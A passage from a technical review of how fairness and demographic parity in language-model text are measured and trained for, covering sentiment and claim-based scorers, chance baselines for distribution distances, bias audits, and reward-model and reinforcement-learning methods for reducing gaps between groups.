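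The distance also counts harmless differences. Pronouns alone could bring it close to 1 for stories about Mary and John, so someone still has to decide which differences matter and choose a scorer that detects them.

### Sentiment, toxicity and regard

The oldest scorers for generated text rate its tone. They usually measure sentiment, toxicity (how rude or hateful a text is), or regard, which Sheng and colleagues introduced to measure the attitude a text conveys toward the group it mentions. "She was delighted with the money she had stolen" has cheerful wording but conveys low regard for the woman. None of the three measures would distinguish calling someone a nurse from calling them a surgeon.

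Huang and colleagues tested how well three sentiment scorers agree with people. They had two annotators rate each of 100 generated sentences, then compared these ratings with each scorer's using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Scorer | How it works | Accuracy on a standard test | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Commercial sentiment service | Not reported | 0.75 |
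| BERT classifier | Neural network trained on labeled sentences | 92.7% | 0.79 |
| Opinion words | Positive words as a share of all opinion words | 69.6% | 0.67 |

The word counter is the least accurate of the three, but it was included because a name or a country can't affect its score. Either might affect the scores from the other two, since earlier tests had found race and gender bias in many sentiment systems.

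A high correlation with human ratings doesn't rule out this kind of bias. If a scorer subtracted 0.05 from every text that mentions Syria, it would still rank a mixed set of sentences almost correctly, but the measured distance between texts that are identical apart from the country would be about 0.05. Errors unrelated to the text or the group are less dangerous because they blur both distributions, so with enough samples they can shrink the measured distance but not increase it. To validate a scorer for parity, researchers would need to compare its errors between groups, which a single overall correlation doesn't do.

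### Comparing what the texts say

Tone matters less when answers are long and polite. In *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the texts in existing benchmarks are too short to reveal subtle differences. One example is *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a collection of free-form prompts about gender, race, religion and ideology. Its texts are about 130 characters long by Xu and colleagues' count, whereas GPT-4's answers average over 600.

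Their own method, FiSCo, compares answers claim by claim:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. For each pair of answers, it checks whether each claim in one follows from the other. The similarity of the pair is the share of claims that do, counted in both directions.
3. A statistical test compares the similarity of answers from different groups with the similarity of answers from the same group.

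If two answers contain five claims each, and three claims from one and four from the other have support, their similarity is $7/10$. The third step gives the method a baseline for random variation, because two answers for the same group also differ. With ten answers per group, there are 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them. The test assumes that these pairs are independent, but they reuse the same 20 answers, so its p-values are only approximate.

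To validate FiSCo, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate three sets of ten answers to each of 82 questions. Two sets used the same persona and the third used a different one. They then tested whether each method could identify which sets came from the same persona.

| What the method compares | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|
| Regard | 0.50 |
| Toxicity | 0.51 |
| Sentiment distributions | 0.61 |
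| Embedding similarity | 0.65 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.67 |
| Claims (FiSCo) | 0.70 |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so similar texts get similar lists. Toxicity was zero for nearly every answer, so comparing it scored 0.51, about the same as an uninformative method. FiSCo did only slightly better than simple word overlap. The personas could also differ in ways other than their group. In one example, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had over ten years of work experience, so different career advice would be reasonable. The experiment therefore shows that FiSCo detects differences in content, but people still have to judge whether those differences are unfair.

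Across nine models from 2024 or earlier, FiSCo found significant differences in between 5 percent (Claude 3 Sonnet, gender) and 37 percent (Mistral 7B, race) of cases. The test uses a significance level of 5 percent, so the lowest figure is about what chance would produce. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less biased, but Llama 3 70B had higher rates than Llama 3 8B for both age and race.

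The choice of similarity measure can determine the result. CAFFE, the testing tool from *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, generates prompt pairs from 1,508 stereotypes and fails a pair if the two answers are less than 0.9 similar. On 10,858 pairs of answers from GPT-4o mini, 75 percent failed under latent semantic analysis, which infers meaning from the words that tend to occur together. At most 6.3 percent of the same pairs failed under a measure based on BERT embeddings, so a similarity of 0.9 evidently means something different on each scale.

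CAFFE's developers made latent semantic analysis the default measure because it detected the most "fairness bugs". A measure that failed every pair of answers would do best by that standard, and they had no human labels to show which failures were real. One of their prompts asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and its counterpart asks the same about straight men. Good answers to the two should differ. The developers acknowledge that answers can differ and still be appropriate, and they leave the final judgment to a human tester.

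When a correct text exists, the scorer can measure quality instead. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compares generated radiology reports with the reports in the data set. The gap $\Delta M$ is the difference in score between the best-served and worst-served groups. Equally poor reports for everyone would also have a small gap, so the paper ranks models by $M/(1+\Delta M)$, where $M$ is the average quality. A model with an average of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1 scores about 0.55, so it ranks above one that gives every group 0.5. Like any single number that combines quality and equality, this score implies a particular trade-off between them.

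### How large a gap chance produces

Two finite samples of scores almost never match exactly, so the measured distance is positive even for a model with no gap. The expected distance for such a model is easy to calculate if its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each sample contains $n$ of them.

At a threshold $\tau$, the share of scores above it varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)/n}$. The difference between two samples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\tau(1-\tau)/n}$. For large $n$ this difference is approximately normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average absolute difference over all thresholds, and $\int_0^1 \sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}\,d\tau = \pi/8$, so

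$$\mathbb{E}[W_1] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{8} = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{4\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.44}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Samples per prompt | Expected distance with no real gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |

The constant is smaller when scores cluster together and rises to 0.56 when half are 0 and half are 1. Huang and colleagues measured 0.13 for the baker and the accountant with 1,000 samples per prompt. With 25 samples per prompt, chance alone would have produced about two thirds of that value.

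Adding more templates doesn't solve the problem. Distances are never negative, so their errors don't cancel when averaged. For a model with no gap between groups, the average distance over a thousand prompt pairs with 25 samples each would still be about 0.09. Random errors in the difference between mean scores do average out, because they favor each group equally often.

Huang and colleagues also had people score 50 continuations each of "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you". The distance between the two sets of scores was 0.333 for the original model and 0.056 for one they had trained to reduce the gap. The first distance is far too large to be chance, while the second is about what you would expect from two sets of 50 if there were no real gap.

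A shuffling test gives a baseline without assuming that the scores are evenly spread. The researcher pools the scores from both groups, splits them at random into two sets and computes the distance between them, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the distance between the real groups is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled distances, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Prompts and decoding settings

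Taking more samples makes a measurement more precise for one prompt under one set of conditions, but the result can differ under other conditions. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) warned in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* that experimental settings could drastically change conclusions about bias.

The temperature setting can change the measured disparity. Suppose the next word is either "kind" or "cruel", and "kind" has a probability of 0.51 after a woman's name and 0.49 after a man's. If the software samples from these probabilities, the disparity is 0.02. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the likelier word, so every text about the woman says "kind", every text about the man says "cruel", and the disparity is 1. A temperature of 0 can also hide a disparity. If the probabilities of "kind" are 0.9 and 0.6, the disparity is 0.3 under sampling but 0 at a temperature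 of 0, because every text says "kind".

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the measured gap. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for 5 "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT takes to mean either education or engineering. The mix of answers differed between two user names, but became the same when the researchers replaced "5" with "some". Reporting the gap from either prompt as the model's gap would be misleading.

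### Audits of tone and explanations

Two audits from 2026 tested for differences in how models phrase their answers. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice. They used 30 prompts and eight identities, each a combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Each prompt began with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", and each model answered each prompt once per identity.

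Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women. The difference was 0.33 words per 100 for US-born younger men (p = 0.012), or about one extra hedge in every two answers. Llama's answers were 0.20 less positive, on a scale from −1 to 1, for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men (p = 0.047).

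Eight identities form 28 pairs, which makes 112 tests across two models and two measures. If there were no real differences, we would expect five or six tests to have p-values below 0.05. The paper's tables of the largest gaps contain three. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests, and they describe their findings as hypotheses for others to replicate. The lack of refusals is the more secure result, at least for harmless questions about careers.

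Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, studied how models justify decisions about people. Each of 80 prompt templates stated a decision, such as a rejected job application, and asked for an explanation. The templates covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Five models explained each case twice, with only the person's demographic details changed, which gave 400 pairs. Veldanda compared the explanations using eight measures of features such as length, sentiment, hedging and reading level.

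All eight showed "significant" disparities, with p-values below $10^{-62}$, but this result means very little. Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference within each pair was typically above zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, so almost any variation in wording gives a significant result, including variation between two names from the same group. A comparison with a harmless edit, which Yang and colleagues recommend, would have provided a meaningful baseline.

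The signed differences are more informative because they can cancel out. Veldanda reports 25 of them, one for each combination of five measures and five kinds of group comparison. Four are significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about one expected by chance.

| Comparison | Measure | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Length | +17.3 words |
| Women minus men | Distinct reasons | +1.25 |
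| Muslims minus Christians | Distinct reasons | −1.55 |
| Muslims minus Christians | Reading level | +0.58 school grades |

The religious comparison uses only eight templates. These results suggest a few specific patterns to investigate, but they are much weaker evidence of bias than the p-values for the absolute differences make them seem.

### When the user's name signals the group

Eloundou and colleagues studied the fairness of OpenAI's models toward the person using the chatbot. ChatGPT may know a user's name from Memory, which stores facts from earlier chats, or from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. The researchers took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers with different names for the user. They analyzed 1.1 million distinct prompts, sorted into 66 tasks such as writing a story or a résumé.

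This design avoids a difficulty with stories about Mary and John. Because the group isn't part of the request, the answers usually don't need different pronouns, and for most tasks a model could reasonably give every user the same distribution of texts.

GPT-4o acted as the judge, reading two answers to the same prompt and deciding whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. When the researchers told it which answer went to whom, it called nearly any difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the genders. They therefore withheld the genders and had it infer which answer would stereotypically go to the woman and which to the man.

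Even a model that ignores names will sometimes produce a stereotypical pair by chance. Eloundou and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the rate of reversed stereotypes:

$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reversed stereotype})$$

Suppose half of all answers suggest education projects and half suggest engineering projects, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman then gets education and the man gets engineering. In another quarter, the reverse happens, so the net rate is 0.

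In this simple case, the net rate is a demographic disparity. Let $p$ be the share of women's answers that suggest education and $q$ the share of men's. With independent answers, the net rate is

$$p(1-q) - q(1-p) = p - q$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.4, stereotypical pairs make up 36 percent and reversed ones 16 percent, so the net rate is 20 percent, which equals $p - q$. Unlike a Wasserstein distance, the net rate can be positive or negative, so chance differences cancel over many prompts. Real gaps in opposite directions would cancel too, which is one reason to report tasks separately.

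The net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent on a random sample of chats for every model tested. Open-ended tasks had higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent on story writing, while the newer models stayed below 1 percent on every task. Across four models and several tasks, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before it. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

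With GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions, but the tasks with the highest rates were largely the same.

Eloundou and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its ratings with those of people recruited online. They used 50 answer pairs for gender and ran similar studies for other properties.

| What the judge rated | Correlation with average human rating |
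|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 |
| Use of technical terms | 0.67 |
| Simpler language | 0.48 |

The gender results are therefore the most reliable. The low rates of racial stereotypes are harder to interpret, especially for Hispanic names, because the judge may have missed differences that people would notice. The judge can also be much too confident. For one pair of grammar corrections, it rated the first as simpler with complete certainty, while 55 percent of human ratings favored the second.

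### Do short tests predict longer texts?

Many bias tests measure a single word, because this is quick and requires no sampling. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such tests predict bias in texts that people might request. One test gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. Another checked whether the model interpreted a sentence less accurately when a pronoun contradicted a stereotype, for instance when "she" referred to a physician.

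For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of fictional product users and exercises for English learners. Each text featured one of 40 occupations, and the researchers classified it as about a man or a woman by counting pronouns. They applied three measures to both kinds of test. The gap between the shares of texts about men and women for occupation $o$ is $p_o - (1-p_o) = 2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the share of texts about that occupation that feature a man.

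- Neutrality is the average absolute gap, so it is zero only if every occupation is balanced.
- Skew is the average signed gap, so male nurses and female nurses can cancel, as can male plumbers and female nurses.
- Stereotype is the average gap between texts that match an occupation's real gender majority and texts that contradict it.

Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, for neutrality in the language exercises and for skew in the bedtime stories. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one in three of nine comparisons on average. The four models from Google's Flan-PaLM family showed a similar pattern.

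Two model families, one with three models and one with four, are too few to rule out a modest relationship between results on short and realistic tests. Neutrality, like the Wasserstein distance, can't be negative, so sampling variation gives even a perfectly balanced model a score above zero. Lum and colleagues sampled 30 texts per occupation from the Llama models and 64 from the Google models. A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.15 with 30 texts and 0.10 with 64, which makes small differences between models hard to detect.

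Still, anyone who relies on a short test needs evidence that it predicts real-world bias, and this study found none. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues conclude that there may not yet be enough evidence to treat standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for such bias. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a developer whose product writes bedtime stories couldn't rely on results from language exercises either.

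## Can a language model be trained toward parity, and at what cost?

The easiest way for a language model to satisfy parity is to ignore the word that names the group. If both prompts in every pair produce the same distribution of texts, strong demographic parity holds for every scorer. Huang and colleagues produced a model close to this by applying one of their training methods too strongly. They gave it the prompt "I got a new job as a ___. Starting next week, I will be" twice with the same random seed, filling the blank first with "sheriff" and then with "designer". The two continuations began with the same nine words and had nothing to do with either job.

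Such a model is useless to someone who wants a story about a sheriff. Researchers who train for parity therefore have to check both how much the gap shrinks and whether the text still responds to the group word where it should.

### Penalties on hidden states

Huang and colleagues wanted a small Wasserstein-1 distance between the sentiment scores for a prompt and its swapped version. Measuring that distance during training would take far too much computation, because it would mean sampling many continuations for every sentence. They instead used the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. The probabilities of all later tokens depend on these states, so if they were the same for "baker" and "accountant", the continuations would have the same distribution.

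They first trained a model normally, then continued on the part of the data that contains group words. For a passage $x$ that ends in such a word and its swapped version $\tilde{x}$, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, d\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $h$ stands for the hidden states, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. There were two versions of $d$:

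- The embedding penalty averages the last two layers' states for each passage and measures the angle between the two averages.
- The sentiment penalty first passes the states through a small classifier trained to predict sentiment, then compares the classifier's outputs. Ideally, "baker" and "accountant" keep their different meanings and differ only in ways unrelated to sentiment.

The embedding penalty doesn't guarantee equal continuations even if it reaches zero. When the model generates later tokens, it also uses the earlier layers' states for the group word, and these can still differ.

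The table shows how training toward parity affects the performance of a model trained on news articles, with occupation as the sensitive attribute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A continuation counts as relevant if its embedding is similar enough to the prompt's.

| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Perplexity | Relevant continuations | Continuations that mention the occupation |
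|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Embedding | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

Perplexity hardly changed, even on articles that contain an occupation word. A developer who checked only this standard measure would have missed that the strongest penalties cut relevance by half or more. The drop was even larger for names in one case, where the strongest embedding penalty on a model trained on Wikipedia cut the share of continuations that mention the name in the prompt from 53.5 percent to 0.2 percent.

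Both penalties reduced the measured gaps, and larger values of $\lambda$ usually reduced them further. At a similar level of fairness, the sentiment penalty kept the text more relevant than the other penalty did. It also did well when people scored the texts. The distance between "designer" and "accountant" fell from 0.333 to 0.056. The distance between "Libya" and "Iceland" fell from 0.291 to 0.155, a value that still suggests a real gap.

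These models are now mainly of historical interest, but developers who train for parity still have to choose between the two penalties. A general penalty covers every property of the text, so it also suppresses legitimate differences. A targeted penalty is limited by how accurately its scorer measures the chosen property.

### Two alternatives from 2023

Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023), in *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, trained GPT-2 to minimize the mutual information between its hidden states and whether a sentence refers to a man or a woman. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable helps to predict another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Minimizing it alone can lead to sentences like "She is known for his way of being a doctor", so the researchers added a second training term that keeps GPT-2's original probabilities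 for gendered words once a sentence has mentioned a gender.

In a test on prompts about professions, the ratio of texts about the rarer gender to texts about the more common one rose from 0.421 to 0.837, where 1 means perfect balance. Perplexity rose from 29.37 to 31.39. The test measures which gender the model writes about when the prompt names none, not whether the model describes women and men alike.

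Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, avoided training altogether. Their method, CAFIE, runs the model on the original prompt and on swapped versions, and adjusts the probabilities before sampling each token. With one swapped prompt, a token with probability $P$ after the original and $P'$ after the swapped prompt gets the new weight

$$\big[\alpha\,(1 + \tanh(-\lambda (P - P'))) + (1-\alpha)\big]\, P$$

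Here $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so tokens that are more likely after the original prompt lose weight and less likely ones gain it.

This can overshoot. In their tests on gender, Banerjee and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\lambda$ around 1,000. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.03 after "The woman works as a" and 0.01 after "The man works as a". These settings change its weights to about 0.0003 and 0.02, which reverses the stereotype. The benchmark results suggest a similar reversal in practice. On a test where an unbiased model would prefer the stereotypical sentence in 50 percent of cases, the Pythia model's preference for it fell from 63.4 percent to 43.9 percent for gender.

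On another such test, GPT-2's overall score improved from 60.4 to 55.9, again with 50 as the ideal. Its language-modeling score, the percentage of cases in which it scores a meaningful completion above an unrelated one, fell from 91.0 to 87.0.

### Constraining the reward model

Developers of chat assistants use reinforcement learning to shape how their models answer. They show people pairs of responses to a prompt and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to give the preferred response $y_w$ a higher reward than the rejected one $y_l$. Its predicted probability that people prefer $y_w$ is

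$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, the language model generates responses and learns to produce ones with high rewards.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add the fairness constraint to the reward model. For demographic parity, they compute the average probability $q_i$ that the reward model assigns to the preferred responses in group $i$, and require

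$$|q_i - q_j| \le \gamma$$

for all groups $i$ and $j$ and some small $\gamma$. During training, a penalty grows for as long as the reward model violates the constraint. To save computation, the program compares each group only with one reference group. Other variants use equalized odds or what Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness. The latter involves no swapped prompts. It applies the parity constraint separately at each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

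In this version of demographic parity, unlike the one in earlier sections, a "positive outcome" means that the reward model agrees with the human choice, so the constraint requires the model to predict preferences equally well for every group. This is closer to the accuracy parity of Sicilia and Alikhani than to equal scores for generated texts. Suppose people preferred patronizing answers for women and substantive ones for men. A reward model that gives their choices an average probability of 0.8 in both groups satisfies the constraint, but a language model trained on its rewards would learn to give women patronizing answers.

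Choi and colleagues also give a bound on how much fairness can deteriorate during reinforcement learning. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between groups, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the language model before this training and $\pi$ the model after it. The bound is

$$\Delta(\pi) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution of responses. The bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the probability of any outcome changes by at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. If one group's rate rises by this much and another's falls by as much, the gap grows by $2\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2} = \sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$.

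The argument works if $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the largest divergence within any group. But the training objective uses the average over all prompts, so the bound can fail for small groups. Suppose group $b$ accounts for 10 percent of prompts and training changes only its rate, from 0.5 to 0.6. The divergence is about 0.02 within the group but 0.002 on average, so the bound allows the gap to grow by 0.063 when it has grown by 0.1. The bound is also loose. At a divergence of 0.5 it allows a gap of 1, the largest possible, and training can easily exceed that divergence when responses are several hundred tokens long.

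According to another theorem in the paper, a model trained on constrained rewards is at least as fair as one trained on unconstrained rewards, apart from a small optimization error. This can't be true for every property of the text. In the example with patronizing answers, an unconstrained reward model that predicted the choices for women less accurately would violate parity but pass on less of the bias.

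The experiments used three small models and PRISM, a collection of human preferences. The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. A bias score measures how far the other answers lean toward stereotypes.

| Model | Bias before | Bias with parity constraint | Accuracy before | Accuracy with parity constraint |
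|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 63.91% | 63.20% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 42.14% | 46.55% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 58.97% | 59.18% |

The figures compare the original language model's answers to ambiguous questions with the answers that the constrained reward model rated highest. Without results for an unconstrained reward model trained on the same preferences, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

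In a second test, each language model wrote ten responses and the reward model picked one. With the parity constraint, the average toxicity of the chosen responses was 0.46 times that of ordinary responses for Gemma, but 0.95 and 0.91 times for the other two models. Neither test trained a language model on the constrained rewards, so neither shows whether the fairness would persist after reinforcement learning.

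### Why ordinary reinforcement learning widened the gaps

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to respond with the same advice, assumptions and tone to two prompts that differ only in race or gender, when that difference is irrelevant to the request. This goal is closely related to parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) show in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that, for classifiers, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.

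The demographic difference between paired prompts is sometimes relevant, so the researchers needed labels showing when it is. They built 2,582 pairs, 1,636 comparing Black and white people and 946 comparing women and men. One language model wrote the pairs and another labeled them, following a policy developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | What good answers look like | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
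| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Answers that use the attribute | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is labeled dependent if, for example, the attribute changes a health assessment or requires the answer to list different people. The researchers acknowledge that such labels reflect moral judgments that people could dispute.

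The experiment first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. The resulting model treated groups very similarly but wasn't very helpful. It was then trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

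GRPO made the model more helpful but increased the differences between groups. To find out why, the researchers took answers without group words and scored each under both prompts of its pair. The same answer got a higher reward under the white prompt than the Black prompt in 69 percent of cases, and under the male prompt than the female prompt in 74 percent.

| Comparison | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
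|---|---|---|
| White minus Black prompt | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male minus female prompt | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The average of the two numbers in each row, about 0.24, is a constant preference for white and male prompts. It has no effect on GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Half the difference between the two numbers, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus that answers receive under the prompt they were written for. This bonus affects training because it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

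### Four training objectives

The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose there are two ways to answer a question, a warm one and a direct one, with these rewards:

| Answer | Prompt about a woman | Prompt about a man |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 6 | 4 |
| Direct | 4 | 6 |

GRPO trains the model to give warm answers about women and direct answers about men. Four tested objectives counteract this by connecting the prompt about a woman with the prompt about a man during training.

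Response Matching penalizes differences between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same text so far. Like Huang and colleagues' embedding penalty, it penalizes all differences, including harmless ones in names and pronouns.

**Reward Symmetrization** scores each answer under both prompts, swapping the group words in the answer as needed, and trains on the average. Both answers in the example then get 5, so training doesn't reward tailoring them. But averaging doesn't penalize the gap between an answer's two rewards. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one with 5 and 5.

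**Reward Expectation Matching** penalizes the squared difference between the mean rewards $\mu$ and $\mu'$ for the two prompts. Leaving out a small correction for sampling, it changes the training reward of an answer to the first prompt from $r_i^{\text{GRPO}}$ to

$$r_i^{\text{GRPO}} - \alpha(\mu - \mu')(r_i - \mu)$$

If the first prompt has the higher mean, training rewards its best answers less and the other prompt's best answers more. The penalty alone could close the gap by making the answers to one prompt worse, so training also needs the ordinary reward to keep quality up.

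Comparing the means is unreliable because each comes from a different prompt. Once the model in the example has learned to tailor its answers, both means are 6, so there is no gap to penalize. A gap can also appear without any change in the answers. Reward models learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 1 to every reward under the man's prompt would fit the human preferences equally well but create a gap of 1.

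**Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** solves both problems by scoring the two sets of answers under the same prompt. Under the woman's prompt, it compares the answers written for her with those written for the man, after swapping the group words. Let $y$ and $y'$ be answers to the prompts $x$ and $x'$, and let $\tau$ be the word swap. The objective is to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

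In the example, the warm answers get 6 under the woman's prompt and the direct ones get 4, a gap of 2. The gap under the man's prompt is also 2. A constant added to all rewards under one prompt cancels out. Answers now lose credit for scoring well under their own prompt and gain credit for scoring well under the other.

The swap follows fixed rules that change "she" to "he" and "Black entrepreneur" to "White entrepreneur" but leave "Black Friday" unchanged. The rules don't change names or subtler cues, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

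### Matching means or whole distributions

Both matching objectives compare only mean rewards, so they are forms of score parity with the reward model as the scorer. They would therefore allow one group to get a mix of very good and very bad answers while the other gets consistently average ones, which strong demographic parity would rule out.

In principle, the program could sort the 16 rewards on each side, pair them by rank as Jiang and colleagues do, and penalize the differences. But with only 16 scores per side, this penalty on the Wasserstein-1 distance would push the model to correct gaps that are only noise, whereas chance differences between means tend to cancel over many training steps.

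Matching whole distributions would still require scoring answers under the same prompt. In the example with warm and direct answers, every answer gets a reward of 6 under its own prompt, so the two reward distributions are identical even though the answers are completely different. Even under the same prompt, equal reward distributions would show parity only for this reward model.

### What the training achieved

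The researchers trained each version for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs and tested it on pairs it hadn't seen. Three language models scored the answers on whether their substance, tone and assumptions about ability would be the same for the other group, and whether they contained unsolicited comments about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO had the lowest score on all four criteria, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the highest overall score. All versions ended with similar rewards on prompts that don't mention people, so the gain in fairness came with little loss of general helpfulness, at least as measured by the reward model used in training.

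The judges' scores are noisy. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on invariant pairs, where 1 is perfect. Each judge also saw one answer at a time and had to estimate how the other group's answer would read. Taking the median of the three judges and averaging over many pairs reduced the noise.

In the sample answers, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was asked how to help a Black grandmother choose a Medicare plan. It called for "culturally competent" support and recommended special programs for Black seniors, but mentioned neither for a white grandmother. After Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, both answers gave ordinary practical steps. Reward Symmetrization was less reliable. One model trained with it gave a man a neutral comparison of mortgages but told a woman that fixed rates were safer because women earn less and interrupt their careers.

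Response Matching did well on tests with a single forced choice but much worse on longer answers, because small differences in next-token probabilities add up. If each token has a 1 percent chance of differing, the chance that two 400-token answers are identical is $0.99^{400}$, or about 2 percent, and one early difference can change everything that follows. In one pair, the model described the female change-management executive as a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion", but described the male executive's job in general terms and wrote that gender doesn't matter.

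BBQ, the main test in Choi and colleagues' experiments, did not detect any of this. By its bias score, every trained model was less biased than the starting model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, whose longer answers had become worse on all four criteria. The reported improvements on BBQ are therefore weak evidence that training reduced bias in open-ended text.

The methods slowed the growth of the gaps, but none restored the starting model's invariance. One gap was how much a person's race or gender changes the odds that the model answers yes to a decision such as a loan. After training with Reward Expectation Matching, this gap was far larger than the starting model's. Doubling the penalty strength $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 narrowed it further for the transformed version, but also lowered the reward and the judges' scores. The starting model is a demanding standard, though,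 because its invariance came from training that avoided people altogether, and it was much less helpful.

Real assistants also handle requests where the group matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the new objectives only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores for dependent pairs stayed close to the starting model's under the new objectives but fell under ordinary GRPO. However, the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as it did under ordinary GRPO. When the correct answer treated two groups differently, the model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching was right less often than the one trained with ordinary GRPO.

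## When should text about different groups differ?

A counterfactual prompt pair tests fairness only if the changed word shouldn't affect the answer. That assumption is reasonable for some requests but not for others.

### Three prompts

Suppose a manager asks a model for a reference letter and tells it that the employee ran a store for three years, cut waste by a tenth and trained six people. The employee is named Emily in one version of the prompt and Jake in the other. The name isn't evidence of how well the employee did the job, so apart from pronouns the two letters should follow the same distribution. If the letters tend to praise Emily's warmth and Jake's leadership, an employer may hire Jake for the wrong reason. Parity is a good criterion here if the scorer detects what matters, such as whether a letter mentions leadership.

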